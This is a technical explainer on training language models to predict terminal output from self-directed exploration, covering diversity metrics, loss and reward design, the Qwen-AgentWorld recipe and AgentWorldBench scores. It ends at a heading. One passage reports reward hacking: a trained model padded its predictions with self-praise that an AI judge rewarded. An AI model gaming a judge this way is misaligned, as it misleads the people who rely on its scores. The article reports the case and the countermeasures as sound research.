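Clustering helps avoid counting near-duplicates as different experiences. An embedding model converts text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The experimenter cleans each command and its output as before, embeds them, pools the results from both explorers, and uses a program to group similar lists. The experimenter then counts how many groups each explorer reaches. Pooling is essential because groups made separately for each explorer may not correspond.

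Robotics researchers use embeddings in a similar way. In *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025), trajectories from a standard reinforcement-learning baseline fell into a few dense clusters, while those from a method designed to find several strategies spread widely.

The number of groups depends on the threshold for joining one. A loose threshold puts every folder listing together, and a very tight one reduces the measure to a count of distinct states. A fivefold lead at one threshold may be twofold at another, so a careful experimenter reports results for a range of thresholds. Embedding models also learn mostly from ordinary writing, so they may give `chmod 644` and `chmod 600` nearly identical embeddings, even though only the first lets other users read a file.

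A language model could judge similarity instead. Go-Explore, the older method that Lu and colleagues built on, groups states by hand-written rules, such as whether two game screens look identical at low resolution. Lu and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 whether each new state was "interestingly new". This approach would transfer easily to a terminal. But if the same judge or novelty rule both guides the exploration and measures its variety, the measurement will be biased in the explorer's favor, because the explorer has already been steered toward states that count as new.

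### The effective number of kinds

Counts of states or clusters ignore how often the explorer visits each one. The effective number of kinds corrects for this. If $p_i$ is the share of steps spent in kind $i$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, and the exponential turns it back into a number of kinds.

Suppose two explorers each reach four kinds of state: folder listings, edited files, failed merges and software installations. The first spends a quarter of its steps in each, so its entropy is $\ln 4$, about 1.386, and its effective number is exactly 4. The second spends 97% of its steps on folder listings and 1% on each of the other kinds. The listings contribute 0.030 to its entropy and each rare kind contributes 0.046, for a total of about 0.168. Its effective number is $e^{0.168}$, about 1.18. A plain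 count of the kinds reached is 4 for both explorers, even though the second spent nearly all its steps on folder listings.

This formula still treats any two kinds as completely different. The Vendi score takes partial similarity into account. For $n$ recorded states, the experimenter fills an $n \times n$ table $K$ with similarities from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and divides every entry by $n$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result, which add up to 1, take the place of the shares:

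$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

If all the states are unrelated, the score is $n$, and if all are identical, it is 1. For two listings with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is about 1.38, so the second listing adds about 0.38 of a kind. The similarities usually come from embeddings, so the score misses differences that the embeddings don't capture. Computing the full table of similarities is impractical for a million states, but an experimenter can score equal-sized random samples from each explorer.

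For the terminal, the effective number of cleaned states is probably the best single measure, with the plain count reported alongside it to show whether rare states exist. If Li's fivefold figure is a plain count, the effective number could have barely changed.

### When variety helps a predictor

A competent agent rarely runs `mkdir notes` twice or merges two conflicting shopping lists without looking at them first. A predictor trained only on competent sessions may therefore predict that every command will succeed. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports this kind of problem in world models for simulated control tasks and games. The behaviour in expert play alone varied too little, and this was a significant source of false predictions. The remedy was to mix in random, curiosity-driven and human play, often switching between behaviours within an episode.

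*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) summarises earlier research on language models and board games that explains this. Models trained on random legal moves recovered the rules better than models trained on the best moves, because a model can learn what a strong player would do without learning everything the rules allow. But random movement keeps doubling back, as when a terminal explorer alternates between `cd notes` and `cd ..` without reaching anything new. The paper therefore also tests random walks that are not allowed to revisit a state.

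Variety stops helping when the new states are ones nobody needs. An explorer could fill a disk with thousands of odd combinations of file permissions, and a predictor that learned to predict them all would be no better at predicting software installations. Variety can also leave too few examples of each kind of event. If 10,000 transitions are spread evenly over 100 kinds, there are 100 examples of each, but with 5,000 kinds there are only two, which may be too few to learn the layout of a merge report.

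*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) gives the broadest evidence that visiting more varied states can fail to make a world model more useful. The study compared 24 intrinsic rewards in a common system, with equal numbers of steps in each environment, and judged each world model by how well it supported control of a simulated body or a game character. Many of the rewards that favour rarely seen states beat random exploration across 25 body-control tasks but gave no benefit in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting. Rewards based on prediction error or uncertainty did better overall. The best method in Craftax still reached only 51% of the score of a system with task rewards, whereas many methods matched that system in body control. None of the models were language models, and good control is not the same as accurate prediction, but the results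 caution against treating the number of states visited as the goal.

### The equal-data comparison

An ablation is an experiment that changes one ingredient, here the source of the training data, and keeps the rest fixed. The experimenter trains several copies of one starting model, each on the same amount of data from a different explorer, and gives them all the same test.

| Rival data | Who picks the commands | What it would mean if self-discovered data did better |
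|---|---|---|
| Random | A program drawing from a list of commands and file names | The model's choices are worth more than chance |
| Task-driven | An agent working on set tasks | Free exploration reaches useful situations that the tasks miss |
| Instructed | A language model told to explore widely | The exploration method adds something that a prompt does not |

A comparison of self-discovered and task-driven data should use the same number of tokens and a similar number of transitions, because one explorer's outputs may be much longer than another's. The task-driven data also has to be good, since weak tasks would make the self-discovered data look better by comparison. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) reports that tasks written after exploring an app were more varied, and trained better agents, than tasks written from a description of the app.

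The choice of test commands can also bias the result. Commands from ordinary work favour task-driven data and unusual commands favour exploration, so the experimenter should test both kinds and report the results separately. Repeating the comparison at several dataset sizes would show whether thinly spread data catches up as it grows.

Even a clear win for the self-discovered data would not prove that variety was the cause, since that data might also be cleaner or closer to the test. Training another copy of the model on the same amount of self-discovered data, drawn from only a fifth of the clusters, can settle this. If its score drops to that of the model trained on random data, variety caused the gain.

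*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses part of this design, though not with language models, on 100,000 transitions from each of three explorers. It ranks the variety of their data only "informally", as high, medium and low. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to make the full comparison with a language model that predicts a terminal, though a few come close.

In their text game, Levy and colleagues had the same language model make predictions from evidence gathered by different collectors. Besides random actions, they tried three hand-written policies: an ideal collector, one that followed a curriculum and one that targeted the hardest events.

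| Collector | Growing a plant | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Hardest events only | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Curriculum | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ideal | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The hardest-only collector improved on random actions here but did worse on one of the game's other events (0.74 against 0.97). Levy and colleagues concluded that diverse transitions were key. But the ideal collector relied on its designers' knowledge of the game, and nobody has equivalent knowledge of everything a terminal can do.

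*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that, in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, replacing a model's own moves with random ones in the world-model training data made the resulting agent substantially worse. Random pushes soon trap a box in a corner, leaving little to learn from the puzzle, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the board-game research. A random terminal explorer has the same problem if it deletes a system library. The random version also replaced the model's reasoning with one fixed sentence, so the random moves may not account for the whole drop in performance.

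Lei and colleagues got good results by using random exploration to supplement task training. They first trained agents to reach states the exploration had found, then trained them on tasks as usual. For the small model Qwen3-4B, this raised average success from 86.13% to 92.00% on household tasks and from 49.63% to 55.50% on science tasks, compared with task training alone. The extra stage required more computation, and they did not try to equalise computation in the comparison. Without any task training, the exploration stage raised the household score from 33.53% to 44.92% but lowered the science score from 23.63% to 21.00%.

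## Training a model to predict what the terminal returns

A program turns an explorer's log into training data by splitting it into prediction problems, one for each transition. For `ls -l notes`, the model receives everything in the log up to and including that command, and the right answer is the listing followed by the prompt. A session of 100 commands gives 100 problems, each with a longer history than the one before.

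Chat models learn from conversations between a user and an assistant. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses the same format, with the command in the user's turn and the terminal's output in the assistant's, so standard chat-training software can train a terminal predictor with few changes.

### The loss on the next output

Write $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the real output, and $h_t$ and $a_t$ for the history and the command as before. The loss on one transition is

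$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_t, a_t, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ means the output tokens before the $i$-th. Suppose an output has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The loss is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits. Training adjusts $\theta$ so that those tokens become more likely, then moves on to other transitions. The sum runs only over the output, so the model learns to answer commands and gets no practice at choosing them.

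This is the same quantity as the surprise reward, summed over tokens. Everything in it comes from the log, so nobody has to label anything.

Some output is hardly worth learning from, however. The Qwen Team found that many steps in its data merely repeated the action and added noise to training. Deleting those steps would have left gaps in the history, so the team kept them as input and left most of their tokens out of the loss. A program chooses them by comparing the set of words in the action, $W_{\text{act}}$, with the set in the output, $W_{\text{obs}}$:

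$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|W_{\text{act}} \cap W_{\text{obs}}|}{|W_{\text{act}}|}, \qquad \text{novelty} = \frac{|W_{\text{obs}} \setminus W_{\text{act}}|}{|W_{\text{obs}}|}$$

Apart from the prompt, the output of `echo "buy oat milk today"` repeats four of the command's five words and adds none, so the overlap is 80% and the novelty is zero. The team classes such output as an echo and counts only 5% of its tokens. If `cat` prints a file whose words do not appear in the command, the novelty is 100% and every token counts. A string of random bytes also counts in full, because it shares no words with the command that produced it, so the rule doesn't separate information from noise.

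### What "without human-supervised data in that stage" leaves in

Human-supervised data usually means examples for which a person supplied the right answer, by demonstrating a task or labelling an item. On that reading, IBTimes UK's phrase means that no human demonstrations, labels or set tasks were used while the model explored or while Li trained the world model on the results, though other things people made could still have been used.

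| Ingredient | What people contributed | Does the phrase exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| The commands in the log | Demonstrations, if people had typed them | Yes |
| The right answers | Labels, if the terminal had not supplied them | Yes |
| Goals and success checks | Set tasks, if the explorer had been given any | Yes |
| The base model | The human writing it learned from, probably including manuals and forum posts about terminals | No |
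| The software on the machine | Every program, with its error messages and help pages | No |
| The set-up | The starting disks, time limits and any reward formula | No |

Even the terminal's output is partly human writing. When a merge fails, git prints a conflict report worded by its programmers, and a base model has probably been trained on many examples of that report. Training on a merge that the model discovered for itself would then mostly teach it when the report appears and which file names to put in it.

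How much Li's data improved the model depends on what the model could already do. In the Qwen Team's results, most of the final score was already there before training. On AgentWorldBench's terminal questions, its larger base model scored 55.30 before any world-model training and 57.73 after all of it, while the smaller one rose from 46.13 to 53.96. Li's base model, its score before training, the number of transitions and the computing power used are not public. If Li started from a strong model, the self-discovered data could have added little to a score that was already high.

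The phrase also doesn't rule out supervision by other AI models. A stronger model could have written explanations for the predictor to imitate, or graded its answers, without that stage using any human-supervised data.

### A timestamp and a file size

The most direct way to train a predictor is to minimise the loss above, which is called supervised prediction even when no person supervises it. It is cheap and gives the model feedback on every token. Its weakness is that it treats every token of the real output as equally worth getting right. Suppose two models predict the shopping-list listing:

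```
real:     -rw-r--r-- 1 root root 9 Nov 30 10:15 list.txt
model A:  -rw-r--r-- 1 root root 9 Nov 30 10:16 list.txt
model B:  -rw-r--r-- 1 root root 8 Nov 30 10:15 list.txt
```

Model A correctly predicted everything it could have inferred, but its clock time was off by a minute. Model B did not account for the newline character and is wrong about what the file contains. An exact-match test fails both, and counting wrong characters gives each one error.

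Supervised prediction penalises the model less than an exact-match test does, because the model can spread its probability over several times. But the clock still dominates the loss. If the history doesn't indicate the minute, even the best possible predictor has to treat all 60 as equally likely, which adds about 5.9 bits of loss to every listing. A model that gives the correct file size a 90% probability loses only 0.15 bits on it, so the minute contributes nearly forty times as much loss as the size. Further training can reduce the 5.9 bits only by memorising the times in the log, which doesn't help on another machine.

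### Rewarding a prediction for its meaning

Reinforcement learning offers a way round this, because it can score a whole prediction by any rule the experimenter likes. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, chose closeness in meaning. Their model first reasons in writing about what the action will do and then writes out its prediction $\hat{o}$. An embedding model $E$ turns the prediction and the real output $o$ into lists of numbers, and the reward depends on the distance between them:

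$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{o}), E(o)\big) < \tau_d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The threshold $\tau_d$ sets how close they must be to pass. Yu and colleagues used 0.2 for a text game about household chores. They advise against values above 0.5, which let vague descriptions pass, and values below 0.1, which nearly require an exact match.

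For each problem in the household game, the model writes eight predictions. Training compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the successful answers more likely. If all eight succeed, no answer is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

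Training on easy problems therefore mostly wastes computing power. Yu and colleagues trained a helper model on a tenth of the data, had it attempt each remaining problem ten times, and discarded most of the easy ones. In the household game, this cut the training set from 21,011 transitions to 15,813.

Training made the model much better at prediction. Yu and colleagues tested it on 512 unseen transitions from the household game and 512 from a customer-service simulation, in which the model predicts both database responses and customers' replies. The share of predictions that earned the reward rose from 16.8% to 76.2% in the game and from 18.9% to 73.8% in customer service. A model can learn to score well with an embedding model without predicting any better, so two people also judged 400 predictions without knowing which came from the trained model. They accepted a prediction only if it contained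 everything critical to the task. By this standard, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% in the game and from 13% to 61% in customer service.

Those figures compare the model with itself before training. Yu and colleagues also trained a supervised predictor on the same data, but they compared the two trained models only on their success as agents and on what they forgot, so it is unknown whether the supervised one predicted less accurately. The two models also differed in more than training method. The logs contain outputs but no reasoning, so the supervised model had to answer without reasoning first.

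### When the gist is not enough

In one example from the household game, the trained model predicted that a kitchen counter would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The counter actually held butter knives, sponges, forks, a mug, a soap bottle, a spatula, a spoon and wine bottles. The model had learned to describe the kind of thing it would see, but it left out the number that the game attaches to each object.

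Small errors matter more in a terminal. Model A's listing, with the wrong minute, would pass the embedding reward. Model B's almost certainly would too, since one wrong digit hardly changes a line's meaning. Yu and colleagues had this problem with database responses, where a missing field barely changed the embedding. They switched to ROUGE-L for those responses, which measures how much of one text's word sequence appears in another. ROUGE-L catches missing fields but brings back some of the trouble with timestamps.

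Long outputs add another difficulty. When Yu and colleagues extended the method to terminal tasks, they cut the middle out of the target for any response longer than 128 tokens, keeping only the first 50 and last 50 tokens.

Their results also show that training on self-discovered data can make a model worse if the data isn't filtered. The small model that collected the household transitions made invalid moves 43.2% of the time. Without the filter for easy problems, those moves dominated the training, and the trained model completed only 2.9% of household tasks, against 13.0% before any training and 32.6% with the filter. On data from a script that made no invalid moves, leaving out the filter did little harm. With the filter, however, the small model's data produced a better agent than the script's data on the game's standard test tasks (34.4% against 26.5%). A terminal explorer that fills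 its log with "command not found" could cause the same drop in performance, and the remedy is probably to thin out the repeats rather than to replace the explorer.

Yu and colleagues excluded more than Li's phrase does, using no expert demonstrations, success signals or annotations from a stronger language model, but they still gave their explorer tasks. Their data came from three attempts at each of 2,048 household tasks and six at each customer-service task. They note that such data may miss rare failures and unusual actions that the model seldom tries. Exploration without tasks is meant to fill that gap.

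Li could have used either method. The keyword "reinforcement learning" in IBTimes UK's article might refer to the predictor's training as well as the explorer's.

### The Qwen Team's three stages

The most complete published recipe, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, combines the two routes. The Qwen Team trained two models, one with 35 billion parameters (3 billion active at a time) and one with 397 billion (17 billion active). The models learned from more than 10 million trajectories in seven domains: terminals, software engineering, web search, calls to external tools, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers.

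| Stage | Data | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Nearly all of the trajectories, plus specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity | The next-token loss on outputs, with no written reasoning |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7,094 trajectories, 1,580 of them from terminals | The next-token loss on written reasoning followed by the output |
| Reinforcement learning | 92,308 trajectories, 34,125 of them from terminals | A score for the finished prediction |

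Continued pretraining teaches the model facts about how environments respond. Specialist texts belong in this stage because a terminal or website can display almost anything. A model that simulates a hospital's records system, for example, needs to know some medicine.

Fine-tuning teaches the model to reason before it answers. Since the logs contain no reasoning about what the machine will do, a general-purpose model wrote three attempts at each problem and a separate judge picked the best. The team dropped a problem if its best attempt was poor, which left 69.2% of the candidate problems.

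One terminal example shows why the model reasons before it predicts. The command requests a page from a local web server and pipes the reply into a Python tool that formats JSON data. The terminal history shows that Node.js, which the server needs, is missing. The model infers that the server never started, so nothing is listening on its port, the request will fail without a message, and the Python tool will receive empty input. It can then predict the error the tool will print. A model that had to predict the output immediately would have to make all these inferences without writing them down.

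In the reinforcement stage, a language model judge compares each prediction with the real output and scores the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The reward is five times the average, so it runs from 5 to 25. For some problems, a small program can also check the answer and award 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's and the program's scores in a ratio of nine to one.

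The judge's instructions address the timestamp problem by setting a different standard for each type of output. Output that follows from the session's history, such as the contents of a file the session created, must match exactly. Software versions and files that existed before the session only need to be plausible and in the right format. Times and process numbers only need the right format and a sensible range. Under these rules, model A's listing passes and model B's fails, a result that neither exact matching nor embedding distance produces.

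But someone has to write those rules, and a model can learn to exploit a judge. The Qwen Team's model began adding self-praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because the judge gave such text higher scores. The warning sign is that the judge's scores rise while the results of the program's checks stay flat. To counter this, the team used the program's checks, the exact-match rule, and software that shows the judge only the predicted output.

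Two simpler rewards did worse. The first had a judge decide whether the new prediction or one from an early version of the model was closer to the real output. Progress was slow because the judge gave only a yes or no, and its answers were inconsistent when both predictions looked plausible. The second had a judge decide whether a prediction could have come from a real machine. This barely worked, because the judge was guessing once predictions were nearly identical to real output.

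Problems from one session share most of their history, and reinforcement learning on several of them soon collapsed. The team therefore used only one problem from each session, which is a reason to prefer many short explorations to a few long ones.

### Where the Qwen Team's data came from

The Qwen Team drew its data from three sources, each shaped by people or tasks. It ran agents on automatically generated tasks, collected public records (including recordings of terminal sessions), and reused trajectories left over from training its other models. Software wrote and refined 12 versions of the instructions that open each session, the longest about 1,100 lines, and human reviewers approved the final texts.

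The public recordings included unusual command sequences, rare errors and other cases that predefined tasks tend to miss. The recordings were noisy and often incomplete, so the team needed several AI agents to clean, divide and grade them. Exploration like Li's is another way to reach such cases, and its records are complete from the start because the experimenter controls the machine. However, the unusual cases in the public recordings came from real use.

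Li's data also appears to come from terminals alone, which need not limit the model. In one experiment, the Qwen Team trained a 35-billion-parameter model on terminal data using only the reinforcement stage, with no prior world-model training. Its terminal prediction score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 within 100 training steps, and its score on software engineering rose from 52.0 to 63.5. Terminal data alone can evidently teach a model a good deal about how computers respond. But that data came from agents with tasks, and no comparable figure exists for data from free exploration.

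### How a trained predictor goes wrong

If `todo.txt` was on the disk before the session began, the model has no basis for predicting what `cat todo.txt` will print. In the training records, the loss stays high the first time a session prints such a file, however long training lasts, but falls close to zero the second time. Experimenters can help by describing the starting machine in more detail or by beginning each session with commands that list its files and programs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* calls missing state the bottleneck when a world model replaces a real environment, because predictions become less faithful without a detailed description of the starting state.

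Hidden state leads the model to invent file contents. When it trains on the output of opening a file it hasn't seen, it is trained to produce specific text it could not have known, so it probably learns to write a fluent guess. One check is to ask for the same prediction ten times. If the file holds a shopping list in one answer and a meeting agenda in another, the model is making the contents up. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because the model may have memorised a file from its training data or may be repeating the same guess.

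A model can learn to make its predictions look like terminal output well before they are accurate. Over 440 steps of reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen model's format score made 90% of its total improvement in the first 90 steps. Its factuality score rose only from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 and remained the lowest of the five scores. Predicting that a failing command will succeed, such as one that deletes a missing file, is a particularly damaging mistake. The Qwen Team tests for this with commands that are certain to fail, and a program checks that the prediction contains an error.

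Some output can't be predicted even when nothing is hidden. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, a Python program sets its random-number generator to a known starting point. This fixes the numbers that follow, but no language model can realistically calculate them by reasoning. The trained model identified this limit and produced output of the right form instead. Such predictions can still be tested for consistency. For instance, two identical files must have the same checksum, even if the model has to make it up. As with random bytes, output is unpredictable in this way if the training loss falls only on examples the model has already seen.

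A predictor can also lose abilities it had before. Yu and colleagues found that after training on the household game, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, fell from 77.3% to 67.2% with supervised prediction, but only to 74.9% with reinforcement learning. The stronger Qwen3-8B, trained on customer service, lost less than one point either way. Supervised training also changed more of the models' parameters. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own answers, which keeps each change small. The supervised runs also used twice the learning rate, and so took larger steps, which may explain part of the difference.

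Forgetting general skills during training matters even for a model that only predicts terminal output. The Qwen Team's model had to predict what `wc -c` would print for a file it had seen several steps earlier. It counted the characters one by one, including newlines, and got the correct answer of 53 bytes. This required counting and recalling the file's contents as well as knowing the command. Running a few general tests on each training checkpoint would show whether such skills are declining. If they are, the usual remedy is to mix ordinary text back into the training data.

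## Testing the model against GPT-5.6 Sol

The name AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2, which appears in the tags of IBTimes UK's article, suggests a second version of the terminal part of AgentWorldBench. There is no public information on who made that version, what it changed or which items it held out, or on the scores, the settings or the names of any other models tested. The original benchmark, which the Qwen Team published in June 2026, is well documented, and Sol has a published score on its terminal part.

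### From a recorded session to a test item

According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team started by having five frontier models attempt tasks from nine established benchmarks and recording what the real environments returned. For the terminal tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on Terminal-Bench 1.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The team took five steps from each terminal session: the first, the last and three chosen at random from in between. For each step, the model has to predict the output. The first step has no history, so the model can use only the opening instructions and general knowledge. The last step has the longest history, and its output depends most on what earlier commands did.

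The team then kept a random half of the material, leaving 2,170 items across seven domains. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* reports 354 terminal items from 76 sessions. That is 4.7 per session, so the team seems to have removed mostly whole sessions rather than scattered steps. Terminal items average about 12,900 tokens, the shortest of any domain.

The model always receives the real history, even if it predicted an earlier step wrongly, so its mistakes can't build up as they would in a long simulated session. Every command in the test came from a capable agent pursuing a goal. A model trained on free exploration would have seen a very different mix of commands, so a win on this test would show that what it learned carries over to ordinary work.

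### How a prediction gets its score

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, gives the same five ratings as the judge in the Qwen Team's reinforcement learning, each from 1 to 5. The table shows illustrative ratings for a prediction of the output of `ls -l notes` that gives the size of `list.txt` as eight bytes instead of nine.

| Dimension | What the judge looks for | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The output follows the terminal's conventions, such as the shape of the prompt | 5 |
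| Factuality | File contents, returned values and other stated facts are correct | 2 |
| Consistency | The output agrees with itself and with earlier steps | 2 |
| Realism | The output behaves and reads like the real machine's | 5 |
| Quality | Nothing important is missing and nothing is padded out | 4 |

The benchmark averages the ratings and converts them to a scale from 0 to 100. The published averages fit the formula

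$$S = 25\,(\bar{r} - 1)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean rating. Here $\bar{r}$ is 3.6, so the item scores 65. A listing whose only fault is a time one minute out could still score 100. One rating point on one dimension is worth 5 points on an item. A model that leads by 3 points on average has therefore earned one extra rating point on about three items in every five.

The Qwen Team used a version of the Turing test to choose the judge. They gave each candidate a real output and a model's prediction in random order, and the candidate had to pick the real one. They reasoned that a judge able to tell the two apart must be able to detect the small errors that matter for scoring. GPT-5.2 had the highest average accuracy, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was also the strictest of the three, while Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

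The official scorer excludes any prediction that the judge fails to score. If one model produces more unscorable answers than the other, excluding them could inflate its score, so a careful report would include the number of exclusions.

### The published terminal scores

The following scores all use GPT-5.2 as the judge and the benchmark's own instructions. The scores for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol come from *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, and the others from *Qwen-AgentWorld*.

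| Model | Terminal score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 60.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.18 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, larger model | 57.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.76 |
| Qwen3.5, larger base model | 55.30 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, smaller model | 53.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.69 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.26 |

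The Qwen Team ran its models with reasoning switched on where possible and a temperature of 0.6, which allows some randomness in word choice. Because the figures come from two research groups, differences of about a point between them mean little.

Even so, five of the models in the table scored higher than Sol on this test, and three of them are general-purpose Claude models that were already available when the benchmark came out. The Qwen Team's larger base model, which had no world-model training, scored less than half a point below Sol. If Li started from a base model of similar strength, and the second version of the test resembles the first, a small improvement would have been enough to overtake Sol.

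A specialist model has also passed a general-purpose OpenAI model before. After world-model training, the smaller Qwen model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the terminal items.

### Sol's record is for doing the work

Besides Sol, the GPT-5.6 family includes Terra, which costs less, and Luna, the fastest of the three. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced them all on 26 June, when OpenAI gave access only to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The wider release followed in July. (Sol had a part in making Luna too, since, as The Decoder reported, it adapted an existing set-up to carry out the smaller model's later training.)

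Sol is known for terminal work because it set a record on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at its launch. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) describes the benchmark as scoring agents on real command-line work. Li's model would need to choose commands to take that test, and nobody has reported that it can. Its win over Sol at prediction therefore gives no reason to think it is better at terminal work.

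The published scores suggest that a model's skill at completing terminal tasks can differ widely from its skill at prediction. Sol set the record for completing terminal tasks, but as a predictor it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only about two points above GPT-5.4.

OpenAI had released newer models by the end of November, when IBTimes UK published its article. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested two of them, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on AI research tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first among 13 models. Neither Astra model appears to have a public score on AgentWorldBench, so it is unknown whether Li's model would also beat OpenAI's current best.

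### What Sol gains from 20 sessions

Li's model is a specialist trained on terminal experience to predict terminals, while Sol is a generalist that gets its instructions when the test begins. Comparing them is fair for deciding which model to use as a terminal predictor. The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether self-discovered experience is especially good training data, because a specialist trained on almost any suitable terminal data might have beaten Sol.

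*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* shows how much a general-purpose model can gain from a little terminal experience, without any training. The researchers had Sol work through Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and took 20 of its successful sessions. Sol then turned those sessions into a "worldbook", a set of reference notes containing recorded transitions, general rules and a list of what to track about a machine. The full system, called Trace2Env, lets Sol consult the worldbook and keep a running record of the machine's state when predicting an output.

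The researchers also ran the same software with the worldbook switched off, which separates the effect of the experience from that of a better working procedure.

| Rating, converted to 0–100 | Sol alone | Sol with the software only | Sol with Trace2Env | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 66.2 | 76.0 | 80.7 | 77.1 |
| Factuality | 41.7 | 44.8 | 50.5 | 44.9 |
| Consistency | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
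| Realism | 52.8 | 58.8 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Quality | 52.9 | 55.4 | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| Average | 55.76 | 60.06 | 65.42 | 60.65 |

Format accounts for almost half of the unassisted Sol's deficit against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the software alone raised Sol's format score by nearly ten points without supplying any facts about terminals. A model trained on thousands of terminal transitions would naturally learn the format. If Induction Labs compared its model with an unassisted Sol, some of the lead could come from formatting, such as where to place the prompt. The five separate ratings would show whether it did, and a lead in factuality and consistency would be far more interesting than one in format.

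With its 20 sessions, Sol gained almost 10 points and passed every other score in the earlier table. Most of the worldbook's benefit came from concrete examples. Adding recorded transitions to a bare list of actions and state variables raised the score by 2.45 points, while adding only the general rules appeared to lower it slightly.

A fair test would include at least two versions of Sol, one with the standard instructions and one with terminal examples. The second version costs more to run. Trace2Env made about five model calls per prediction and cost roughly 19 cents, while Sol alone made one call and cost 4 cents. Sol and the terminal model should also receive the same opening description of the machine and the full history. A small model with a short memory might need the history trimmed, but trimming it for both would take away one of the larger model's advantages.

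The reasoning setting also matters. Sol has a maximum reasoning level and an "ultra" mode that delegates work to several agents, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. Working out that a missing program will make a later command fail takes several steps of inference, so a low setting would probably handicap Sol on the hardest items. At 4 cents an item, running Sol through all 354 terminal items costs about $14, not including the judge, so a small company could easily afford to test it several times at each of several settings.

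### Held out from what?

A tester can hold out items at several levels, and the word "held-out" in IBTimes UK's report doesn't specify one.

| What the tester keeps out of training | What could still leak into it |
|---|---|
| Single steps | Other steps from the same session, which may print the same file |
| Whole sessions | Other sessions in which an agent attempts the same task |
| Whole tasks | Sessions that start from the same disk for a different purpose |
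| Starting disks | Only what many computers have in common, which a world model is supposed to learn |

Trace2Env's results show how much this can matter. Trace2Env removed the sessions that overlapped most with the benchmark, but 42 of the 354 terminal items still came from tasks that appeared among Sol's 20 sessions. The worldbook improved Sol's predictions by 17.9 points on those 42 items and by 3.7 points on the other 312, so 12% of the items accounted for about two fifths of the total gain.

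The pattern was even stronger for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which used the same worldbook. It gained 12.9 points on the overlapping tasks and 0.6 on the rest, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from tasks it had notes on, so the average alone doesn't show that the worldbook taught DeepSeek something general about terminals.

Free exploration could still reveal test answers through the starting disks, even though an explorer with no task is unlikely to repeat an agent's session by accident. An experimenter who needs a varied set of machines might well choose some of Terminal-Bench's. If an explorer printed the files on such a disk, it would give the predictor the answers to later test items. This could happen without any set task or human demonstration, and without any of the test's recorded sessions appearing in the training data.

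Induction Labs could check for this by comparing the files on the explorer's starting disks with those in the test environments, or by searching the training outputs for long stretches of text that also occur in the test answers. The search would have to ignore phrases that appear on many machines, such as git's standard messages, because these will match legitimately. The most informative report would then give separate scores for items with and without a match, as *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* does.

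OpenAI's training data for Sol may also overlap with Terminal-Bench, since the benchmark is public, but outsiders can't inspect the data to check. Any overlap would make Sol harder to beat, so this uncertainty counts slightly in Li's favor.

### Whether the judge has favorites

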